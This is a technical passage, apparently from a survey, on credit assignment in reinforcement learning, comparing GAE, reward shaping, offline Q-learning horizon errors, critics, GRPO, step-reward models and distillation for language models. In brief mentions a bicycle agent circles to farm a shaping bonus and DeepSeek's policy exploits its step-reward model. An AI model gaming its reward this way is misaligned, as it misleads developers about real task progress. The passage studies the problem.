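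| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The sign of the second action's advantage estimate depends on λ. With λ = 1 the policy becomes more likely to repeat the action, because the attempt succeeded and success is better than the 0.8 estimated beforehand, but with a lower λ it becomes less likely to, because the critic's estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.4.

Which sign is right depends on whether 0.4 is accurate. Suppose the 0.8 is accurate and the second action always leads to the same third state. If the true chance of success there is 0.4, the action's true advantage is −0.4. If the true chance is 0.9, the critic is wrong about that state and the action's true advantage is +0.1. Averaging over successful and failed attempts gives these estimates for the second action:

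| λ | After a success | After a failure | Average if the true chance is 0.4 | Average if the true chance is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

If the critic is accurate, all three settings are correct on average, and the +0.2 was just luck. A lower λ then gives the same average with less noise. If the critic is wrong, λ = 1 is still correct on average, while λ = 0 discourages a good action every time until the critic improves. So λ trades variance against bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful, because more samples reduce variance, whereas bias can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

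The discount γ involves a similar trade-off, but it adds bias even when the critic is perfect, because it leaves out real effects that come late. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, TD errors more than about 17 steps ahead have little weight, so information about later rewards has to come from the critic's estimates.

The method trained simulated two-legged robots to run, and to stand up from lying on the ground, with experience equivalent to one to two weeks of real time. The same formula applies to language models, but the critic there takes a lot of extra compute and memory.

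### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A designer can also add a reward for a rough measure of progress, but this often goes wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. The same flaw lets the robot collect its distance bonus by shuttling back and forth.

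Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe potential-based shaping, which avoids this fault. The *shaping reward* for a move is the discounted *potential* Φ of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The proof that this keeps the best policy the same takes only a few lines. Add up the discounted shaping rewards over a rollout of *T* steps:

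$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. If Φ is zero in the final state, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The same is true of an endless rollout with γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, because the last term shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore lowers the return from a given starting state by the same amount under every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. *Q*-values and state values both fall by Φ(*s*), so advantages don't change either.

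Without discounting, the bicycle would earn a total shaping reward of exactly zero for riding in a circle. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change to the reward other than this form of bonus or rescaling may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The ideal potential Φ is *V*\*, the value under the best policy. Klassen (2016) notes in lecture slides that this choice makes the best achievable value zero in every state, which would make learning easy. The shaped reward for an action is then, on average, its advantage under the best policy, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

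For example, the robot at the door can get a return of at most 11, by going right. Moving one tile left puts it ten moves from the dock, where the value is 20 − 10 = 10. The shaped reward for that move is −1 + 10 − 11 = −2, which equals the difference between the left route's return of 9 and the best return of 11. Every move on the right-hand route gets a shaped reward of −1 + 1 = 0. The robot can therefore find the best route by comparing only immediate rewards.

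An agent that already knew *V*\* would have little left to learn, so in practice Φ is a guess. Ng and colleagues tested such guesses on a grid where the agent loses 1 point per step and moves as intended with probability 0.8. They set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward from there to the goal. In another test, where the agent had to collect flags in order, Φ also depended on how many it had collected. They report substantial reductions in learning time.

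The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how soon the learner finds it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with the potential as its initial *Q*-values. Shaping therefore speeds up learning when the potential is good, but a bad potential gives the learner wrong estimates that it has to correct first.

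Generalized advantage estimation is also a form of reward shaping. If the potential Φ is the critic's current estimate *V*, the shaped reward *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) is the TD error. Schulman and colleagues show that their estimator sums these shaped rewards with the steeper discount γλ. The critic acts as a potential that improves during training, so nobody has to design one by hand.

### Before the first success

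A critic learns about reward only from the rewards the agent receives. If every attempt has failed and every estimate is zero, each TD error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the TD errors don't change the policy. A critic with random initial parameters produces nonzero estimates at first, but they are unrelated to the goal, and training on failures gradually moves them toward zero. In the lock example, a critic therefore can't help until the lock has opened at least once. A hand-made potential can help earlier because it contains some of the designer's knowledge of the goal.

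The choice of reward can still make the search for a first success more systematic. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* revisits Koenig and Simmons's 1993 analysis of *Q*-learning, a method that learns the *Q*-values of the best policy by TD learning. The agent starts with all its estimates at zero. If the only reward is 1 point at the goal, the agent wanders at random until it gets there, and the time to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states. If the agent instead loses 1 point at every step, the number of steps needed grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

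The penalties don't indicate where the goal is. But when every step loses a point, a starting estimate of zero is too high, so actions look worse once the agent has tried them, and it moves on to others. The paper confirmed the advantage of penalties on a line of 60 states with the goal at the far end. Penalties also made the action values easier to tell apart. With a discount of 0.95, the best action's value exceeded the alternative's by about 0.05 with penalties and by 0.002 with the goal reward.

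This helps only when there are few enough states to try. In a lock that gives no clicks, every sequence of choices is effectively a separate state. Even a perfectly systematic search would still take about 520,000 attempts on average, half as many as random guessing.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

Even after many successes, a critic may have to carry the reward back over thousands of steps. Research on this problem mostly concerns simulated robots and *offline* learning, where the agent trains on recordings of some other policy. *Q*-learning suits such data because it uses the Bellman equation for the best policy:

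$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

The target on the right uses the next action with the highest value under the critic, rather than the recorded one, so the agent can learn from mediocre behaviour. But it bootstraps at every step, which means it relies on the critic's own estimate of future reward.

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that on a path without randomness, the error in a value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from there to the end. Suppose the one-step errors are independent, average zero, and are typically 0.1 in size. At 4,096 steps from the end, the value is then off by about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. If the errors instead all have the same sign, it is off by about 410. The training loss would be the same in both cases, because it measures only one step at a time.

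Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using another kind of combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The researchers compared one-step *Q*-learning with a version whose targets add up 64 recorded rewards before they bootstrap, which cuts the number of links in the chain by a factor of 64. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and different learning rates helped little or not at all.

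They then tested whether more data would solve the problem. For four hard tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm or steering a humanoid through a huge maze, they generated up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties, such as learning from images. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, wasn't enough either.

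Adding up several rewards before bootstrapping improved the results on many of the tasks. On the cubes, the agent also needed a two-level policy, in which one part picks an intermediate goal and the other works towards it. SHARSA, the researchers' method, shortens the chain for both the values and the policy. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all. The failures therefore seem to come both from value errors and from the policy, which can be hard to learn when it has to map every situation and distant goal to the right action.

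### Longer targets and bad recorded actions

Targets that span several steps have a cost of their own. They include the rewards that the recorded actions earned, so a good action gets a low value if the recorded policy made mistakes soon afterwards. Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in one approximate formula for the error at the start of a task with *H* steps and *n*-step targets:

$$\text{error}^2\approx\frac{H}{n}\,L+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^2H^2\bar A^2$$

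*L* is the average squared error of a single target, and *Ā* is the average advantage of the recorded actions, which is negative if they are worse than the agent's own. With *H* = 4,096 and a typical error of 0.1 per target, one-step targets again give an error of 6.4. With 64-step targets, the error falls to 0.8 if the recorded actions are as good as the agent's own. If they are worse by an average of 0.01 each, the error rises to 40.

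A lock experiment by Xu and colleagues is consistent with this. On perfect recordings, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states, while 64-step targets avoided this growth. When just 0.2% of the later actions in the recordings were wrong, the 64-step method diverged. The formula predicts less than threefold growth if one-step errors stay the same size, so the thousandfold growth suggests that those errors probably grew as well.

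*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) presents a method meant to get the benefit of long recordings without copying their mistakes. It relies on the fact that acting in the best way now is, on average, at least as good as following the recorded actions for a while and then acting in the best way. Suppose a recorded robot lost 5 points over five moves and reached a tile with a value of 12. The value at the start must then be at least 7. If the critic's estimate is 4, the method adds a penalty of (7 − 4)² = 9 to the training loss, which pushes the estimate up. If the estimate is 9, there is no penalty, because a better route may exist. An ordinary five-step target would have pulled that estimate down to 7. A matching penalty pushes down later estimates that are too high to fit with earlier ones.

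They tested this on the humanoid maze, the longest task in a benchmark called OGBench, with a reward only at the goal:

| Training target | Average success over five goals |
|---|---|
| One step | 0% |
| Four steps (the best fixed length) | 38.4% |
| 64 steps | 6.1% |
| One step plus penalties over 64 steps | 75.7% |

No reward in this task is positive, so the true values can't be above zero. In 14 of 15 runs with one-step targets, the average estimate rose above zero and kept growing, to more than 900. With the penalties, it stayed in the possible range. The extra computation slowed training by about 5% in the main comparison. The inequality holds only on average, but the method applies it to single recordings, so a lucky recording in a random environment can push an estimate too high. Abraham and colleagues added random noise to the actions in some tasks, and their method still did at least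 as well as one-step learning.

Xu and colleagues instead choose the length of each target separately. Their method samples a few actions from a model that imitates the recordings, and extends the target through the recorded action only if the critic's estimate for that action is at least as high as for the best sample. On six groups of OGBench tasks, average success was 74%, compared with 49% for fixed eight-step targets and 62% for Abraham and colleagues' method. On eight longer robot tasks of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, a version that applies this test to 25 steps at a time reached 82%, compared with 53% for the better of two fixed lengths, but each of those robot results comes from a single run.

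Of the targets, 77% covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six of the 16 available. A version that always extended its targets did worst on average, so the gain came from choosing which targets to extend. But that choice depends on the critic's own ranking of actions, which may be wrong early in training. The method also reached the goal in only 28% of attempts in the humanoid maze, well below the 75.7% that Abraham and colleagues report for theirs. The ranking of the two methods therefore seems to depend on the training setup.

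### Other ways to shorten the chain

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, replace the step-by-step chain by splitting paths in half. When an agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, the distance to the goal is at most the distance to any midpoint plus the distance from there to the goal. The critic can therefore learn a long distance by joining two shorter ones. In the best case, a 1,024-step path needs ten rounds of joining instead of 1,024 links. Searching all states for the best midpoint tends to pick ones whose distance the critic underestimates, so the method uses only midpoints from the same recording. The researchers report that it often beat earlier methods on robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps, but it applies only to rewards for reaching a goal.

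*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies how agents reach goals. It enlarged a simulated maze to four times its standard size and trained for a billion steps. Its method still worked, but the success rate of an established alternative, which learns by contrasting states the agent reached with others, fell below 30%.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that shortening the horizon can discard information the learner needs to identify the best policy, no matter how much data it has. The paper doesn't establish which tasks and datasets avoid this loss.

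There is also evidence that value learning scales well in easier conditions. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) used small experiments to predict the results of larger ones. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, studied how to divide computing power between a larger network and more updates per piece of data. Both papers studied agents that collect new experience as they learn, and the first used relatively small models, so neither contradicts the failures on long offline tasks.

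Most of these results come from simulation, but *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trained critics for real robots. On long tasks, average success was 91% with its value-learning method and 78% with a common alternative. On short shelf-restocking tasks, the two methods were almost equal, at 99% and 97%. In sample recordings of a robot making tea, where the reward comes only at the end, the estimated value rose as a successful attempt neared completion and stayed lower in a failed attempt after the robot stopped making progress.

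## Do critics and step-by-step rewards repay their cost in language models?

GRPO, which gives every token of a response the same credit, has largely replaced critics in training language models. Critics help robots whose tasks run for thousands of steps, so they might also be expected to help a language model that writes thousands of tokens for a single pass or fail. But assigning credit more finely uses computing power that could go to more attempts.

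### Five ways to assign credit

Suppose a model works through a maths problem in three steps and gets the wrong answer. The first step sets the problem up well, the second contains a slip, and the third follows correctly from the slip. GRPO lowers the probability of all three. Over many attempts, increases in the probability of good set-ups offset these decreases, because good set-ups appear more often in successful solutions than in failed ones. But a single attempt provides little information about which step was wrong.

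One remedy is to have the model finish the solution several times from the end of each step. If 2 of 4 tries succeed from the start, 3 of 4 after the first step and none after the second, the estimated chances of success are 0.5, 0.75 and 0. Each step is credited with the change in that estimate, so the first gets +0.25, the second −0.75 and the third 0. VinePPO, a 2025 method by Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses such *sampled continuations* in place of a critic.

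| Method | Credit for a step or token | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The same for the whole response | Several attempts at each prompt | Slow learning about single steps |
| Critic | Change in predicted return | A second network to store and train | Wrong predictions |
| Sampled continuations | Change in measured success rate | Many extra tokens | Fewer updates for the same budget |
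| Step-reward model | Score from a model trained on labelled steps | Labels for the steps | Reward hacking |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher's probability for the token compared with the student's | Running the teacher on each response | A teacher that is wrong or no better than the student |

### Why PPO failed on long reasoning

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) was the standard algorithm for RLHF before GRPO. It limits the size of each policy update and usually computes advantages from a critic's value estimates, using generalized advantage estimation. *RC-GRPO* (2026) reports that the critic doubles memory use. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open-source developers stopped using critics after DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO. Their reasons were lower memory use, simpler code, and the unreliability of critics' value estimates.

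*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) argues that the unreliable estimates came from poor training of the critic. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) The paper identifies two faults and proposes a repaired version of PPO called VC-PPO.

One fault was that developers commonly initialised the critic as a copy of the reward model, which had learned to score a response only at its last token. The critic's scores for unfinished responses were therefore biased, and the bias varied with the position in the text. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that this favoured shorter responses, so the policy stopped writing the long reasoning it needed. VC-PPO trains the critic before the policy. It generates responses with the policy held fixed and trains the critic on their actual results until it predicts them well.

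The other fault was that the reward signal decayed. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting, a TD error 100 tokens ahead has a weight of 0.95^100, or 0.6%, and one 1,000 tokens ahead has practically none. The final reward then reaches early tokens only through the critic's estimates. If the critic also trains with λ = 0.95, the reward reaches its estimates for early tokens through a long chain of later estimates. VC-PPO uses λ = 1 for the critic, so that every position trains directly on the final result, and keeps 0.95 for the policy to reduce noise. It did significantly better than ordinary PPO on tests of maths, programming and science.

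*VAPO* (2025) keeps both repairs. It also adjusts the policy's λ to the length *H* of the response:

$$\lambda(H)=1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

With α = 0.5, λ is 0.998 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for 10,000. In both cases, the actual outcome gets about 14% of the weight in the first token's advantage estimate, and the critic's predictions get the rest. A larger α gives the outcome more weight.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* describes VAPO as outperforming methods without a critic on long reasoning. VAPO also made other changes, so this doesn't show that the critic was responsible. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), these changes include looser limits on raising the probability of rare tokens and a different way of weighting long and short responses.

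### Critics and batch size

Wei and colleagues compared critics with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The methods shared the same policy objective and differed only in how they estimated the advantage. Wei and colleagues also varied the *batch size*, the number of rollouts per update, which most earlier comparisons had kept fixed.

Batch size matters because averaging over more rollouts reduces noise but not bias. A critic gives less noisy updates, but its errors can point them in a slightly wrong direction. Wei and colleagues measure how well an update points in the true direction of improvement by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match:

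$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

*B* is the batch size, ν is the amount of noise, and *c* is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach. Suppose PPO has *c* = 0.8 and ν = 200, and GRPO has *c* = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 rollouts per update, PPO's cosine is 0.46 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000 rollouts, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.95. The two cosines are equal at about 1,200 rollouts.

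In the training runs, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared as the number of rollouts per update grew. In maths, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 rollouts per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. In the longer task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model ran commands in a terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 rollouts, and the methods tied with 2,048.

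GRPO also seems to need larger batches to catch up with PPO on longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO needed 4 rollouts per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic when attempts lasted 5 steps, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200.

| Terminal tasks | Method | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Medium score | PPO, 128 rollouts per update | 91 |
| Same score | GRPO, 512 rollouts per update | 342 |

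At this budget, the critic saved almost three quarters of the computing time. At 2,048 rollouts per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing time. So a critic saves time when a developer can run only small batches of long rollouts, but adds to it when batches are large.

The terminal results come from one training run per setting. The critics also had an advantage over ordinary critics because they trained on 16,000 rollouts beforehand and could read the tests that graded each task, which the policy couldn't see.

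Much of the benefit may not come from credit for individual steps. In the control tasks, the researchers also ran PPO with λ = 1, where the critic only supplies a baseline to subtract from the final result. At every batch size, this version scored almost the same as the one that relied lightly on the critic's later predictions.

### Critics far from the outcome

A critic can predict returns fairly well and still rank actions poorly. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested this in ALFWorld and WebShop, the household and shopping tasks used earlier to test learned environments. They sampled several actions from the same point in a task, completed the task several times after each action, and checked whether an ordinary PPO critic's ranking of the actions matched the order of their average outcomes. The critic's accuracy fell with distance from the outcome and was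 close to chance for the earliest decisions, where a good critic would be most useful.

PPO also did worse than GRPO in their comparison, with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters:

| Environment | PPO success | GRPO success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% |
| WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Wei and colleagues found the opposite at small batch sizes. Their critics' early training and access to the grading tests could explain the difference, but the tasks and models also differed.

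Liu and colleagues' method, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, which predicts the probability that the task will succeed. Actions that raise this probability earn extra credit. The weight on this credit depends on how well the output has predicted recent results, and falls to zero if it does no better than always predicting the average success rate. SCALE beat the compared methods in most settings, by up to 4.1 points.

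A critic for agents may not need to value every token separately. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a critic's estimates stay fairly stable while the model writes one turn and change mostly between turns. This makes sense because a command's output often reveals more about the chance of success than the command's next word does. Their method therefore estimates an advantage for each turn, then adjusts it for individual tokens without changing the turn's average.

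Critics can also reduce waiting in agent training. GRPO must wait for every attempt in a group to finish, and one may take far longer than the rest. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this wait with a method called SAO, which makes one attempt per prompt and uses a critic instead of a group average. Critic training was unstable, so SAO updates only part of the critic's parameters and first trains it on a large amount of data. *Li²SAO* (2026) treats the errors of an untrained critic as the central problem for this approach.

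*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) suggests that a critic is unnecessary even when the model makes only one attempt per prompt. Its method weights each attempt so that long failures don't dominate the update, and the paper reports that this scales to long training runs and large models.

### Sampled continuations at equal cost

Sampled continuations avoid a critic's prediction errors, but they require generating many extra tokens. In their study of dense rewards in GRPO, Singh and colleagues cut each response at five points and generated four continuations from each cut. If the cuts are evenly spaced and each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, the continuations are 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 as long as the response. One continuation from each cut adds up to the length of 2.5 responses, and four from each add up to 10. Counting the original response, continuations make up 10 of every 11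 tokens, or 91%, which matches the share the researchers measured.

Singh and colleagues tested whether better credit assignment justifies the extra resources it requires. Their 1,668 training runs used six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and maths problems with numeric answers. They wrote down their main hypotheses and comparisons before each study so that they could not pick favourable results afterwards. They gave every method the same budget, measured in both generated tokens and training time.

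On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the continuation reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates. But a budget of 12.25 million tokens was enough for only 50 updates with the continuation reward, compared with 584 for GRPO, and left it 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. This gap is smaller because the computer generates continuations in large, efficient batches and doesn't train on them.

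The researchers also tried fewer continuations and a cheap critic that makes a simple linear prediction from the policy's own internal activations. These are the differences from GRPO on the same model, in percentage points:

| Source of credit | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
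| Cheap critic, change in value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Cheap critic, baseline only | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The −14.9 comes from a repeat with twelve new random seeds, and the 14.3 from the first five. One continuation per cut gave almost as good an update as four, because the randomness of the continuations made up only a small part of the noise. Generating fewer continuations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The critic generated no extra tokens, but it lengthened training by almost a quarter, which turned its small gain into a small loss.

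The gap is partly due to how early the comparison stops. A further test allowed responses of up to 768 tokens and gave each method as much time as GRPO needed to use its full token budget. The variant with four continuations per cut then finished 3.3 points behind GRPO, and the variant with one finished 1.1 points behind, a difference that could be chance. A variant modelled on VinePPO, which makes four updates from each batch, was also 1.1 points behind.

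This doesn't directly refute VinePPO. Singh and colleagues note that the original VinePPO experiment matched PPO's best accuracy up to three times faster and also beat GRPO. That experiment used nine continuations at every reasoning step and models already fine-tuned on the task, so the two experiments differ in more than their accounting.

Seemingly better credit assignment didn't guarantee better training. In a separate study with a higher learning rate, the researchers gave the continuation reward a large weight. Its updates stayed closely aligned with a separate estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy, but accuracy on one measure fell from 25% to 12%. The policy had moved about 30 times as far from the original model as it did with a small weight, which is consistent with over-optimization.

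The study's main limitations are its small models and short responses. With a limit of 380 tokens, 73% of the first responses on Qwen2.5-1.5B were cut off, so the model partly learned to be brief. When the limit rose to 768 tokens, the loss at equal tokens fell from about 14 points to 6.6. The terminal tasks in Wei and colleagues' study allow up to 65,536 tokens, and better credit assignment could help far more when a single reward covers that much text. Continuations would also take more compute there, since each one has to run the rest of the task from a saved copy of the computer.

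### Choosing prompts instead

Singh and colleagues also tested a less compute-intensive use for value estimates, choosing which problems to train on. For each update, a critic predicted the model's chance of success on each of 24 candidate problems. The model then trained on the six with predictions closest to one half, plus two others chosen at random. The critic needed no generated text to make its predictions.

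This selection raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same number of tokens, and by 1.0 and 0.5 points with the same training time. Both models also improved on 1,543 problems that the earlier studies hadn't used. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same set of training problems. Picking eight of the 24 candidates at random didn't help, so the gain came from which problems the critic chose.

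Selecting problems near a 50% pass rate increased the share of groups with something to compare in every setting that used the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Whether the model would fail more than half of the candidate problems predicted the gains better. In that case the selection makes training problems easier, while it makes them harder if the model already solves most candidates. Five of six tests planned in advance agreed with this account, although four of those five predicted only that a gain would be absent or would disappear.

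Selection mostly sped up early training. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with about 78% of the tokens, but on Qwen3-0.6B most of its lead had disappeared by twice the budget. Doubling GRPO's learning rate on that model gave about the same improvement without extra computation. A claimed gain of a point or two from any credit method could therefore be due entirely to a poorly tuned baseline.

### Step-reward models

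A *step-reward model*, also called a process reward model, learns from labelled examples to score each step of a solution. People can label each step as right or wrong, but Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call such labels prohibitively expensive and hard to scale. Labels can also come from sampled continuations. The developer generates these when building the step-reward model rather than at every update, but the labels then describe an older policy.

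DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 lists step-reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The team found it hard to divide general reasoning into distinct steps and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labels didn't scale. The policy also learned to exploit the step-reward model, and retraining that model takes more computing power and complicates the process. These reasons come from one team's experience, not a controlled comparison.

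Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that setting each step's reward to the chance of success after that step can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model can choose a safe method, which works 60% of the time whatever the model does next, or an elegant method, which always works if the second step is right. The current policy always chooses the safe method, and would always get the elegant method's second step wrong.

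| Two-step solution | True chance of success | Sum of chances after each step | Sum of changes in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe method | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Elegant method, done right | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

Adding up the chances makes the safe method look better, because that sum counts the same 60% twice. Adding up the changes in those chances ranks the methods correctly and gives the true difference of 0.4. These changes are advantages, and Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards preserves the best behaviour, provided the advantages are accurate. The sampled-continuation methods above already use changes.

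### Outcome and step feedback in theory

Jia and colleagues also ask whether step labels are necessary. A learner given only the total reward for each recorded rollout can often infer the rewards of individual steps. If a rollout with steps *a* and *b* earns 5 points and one with *a* and *c* earns 3, then *b* is worth 2 points more than *c*. With enough overlapping rollouts, the learner can fit a reward for every step and then use any method designed for step rewards.

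Their Theorem 1 limits the error in a policy's estimated return when the learner does this with *N* recorded rollouts of *H* steps:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here *r̂* is the fitted reward, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the allowed probability that the limit fails. *C_sa* measures *coverage*. It is the largest factor, across all pairs of states and actions, by which the evaluated policy is more likely than the recorded policy to reach the state and take the action there.

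Surprisingly, the theorem requires coverage only of single steps, not whole rollouts. Suppose there are ten steps with two choices each, the recorded policy chooses at random, and the new policy always picks the first option. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, the new policy is at most twice as likely as the recorded policy to take any particular step, so *C_sa* is 2. For the whole sequence, the corresponding ratio is 2^10 = 1,024. The researchers conclude that learning from outcome feedback is statistically no harder than learning from step feedback, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. They suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

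This result is weakest for ordinary text generation, where the state is everything written so far. Reaching a particular tenth state therefore requires nine particular choices. The coverage factor for single steps is then also 1,024, and the advantage over counting whole rollouts disappears. Jia and colleagues note this problem for a related method that trains on preferences token by token. The power of *H* can also be large, since ten times as many steps could require up to 1,000 times as many rollouts to guarantee the same error.

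The theorem also assumes that there are already data that cover good behaviour. It therefore doesn't contradict the exponential gap in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns agents that have to find good behaviour themselves.

### Scores from a teacher

*On-policy distillation* gets feedback on every token from a stronger language model, the teacher. The student model writes a response, and the teacher calculates how probable each of the student's tokens would have been if it had been writing. The weight for a token is

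$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the weight is log(0.1) = −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the weight is +0.59. When their probabilities match on every token, the weights are zero and learning stops. The student trains on its own text, so it learns what to do after its own mistakes, which it wouldn't encounter if it trained only on the teacher's solutions.

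Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* shows how this credit works on a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalized the words that began this wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding words.

The Qwen team compared distillation with reinforcement learning from similar starting points. The first two columns are scores on competition maths and graduate-level science questions:

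| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results in a tenth of the computing time. In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the same maths test from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. Its estimated 9- to 30-fold saving is relative to extrapolated supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

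This success is consistent with Singh and colleagues' result because the two kinds of feedback draw on different sources of information. Continuations measure the student's own success rate, and they use tokens that could have gone into more attempts. A teacher's scores reflect skill that the student lacks, and the teacher can score a response, even an unfinished one, by reading it once without generating any text.

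However, someone has to train the teacher first, and the developer of the strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher. The method also rewards the student for matching the teacher rather than for succeeding at the task. Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because a high score always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But if the teacher assigns high probability to a plausible wrong answer, the student learns to give that answer, and a correct solution by an unusual route can get a low score.

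Zhao and colleagues remove the need for a stronger model by using the same model as both student and teacher. The teacher also sees the reference solution in its prompt, so it can predict better than the student which tokens belong in a good solution. On Qwen3-1.7B, this *self-distillation* beat GRPO on all three maths tests at the same number of training steps, even though its responses were capped at 1,024 tokens and GRPO's at 16,000. GRPO had stalled in these runs. Within 100 steps, more than half of its batches had no reward differences to learn from.

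Self-distillation requires a written solution to each problem, whereas GRPO needs only the answer. Self-distillation's feedback can also emphasize style over mathematics. The teacher and student differed most on stylistic words, which dominated the training signal until the researchers capped how much any one word could contribute.

### Progress scores from a verifier

A language model can also estimate how far a task has progressed. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to rate an attempt on a 20-point scale, then averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the model assigns a 60% probability to 14 and 40% to 15, the score is 14.4. These scores tend to rise as an attempt proceeds, so they can serve as intermediate rewards without special training for the verifier.

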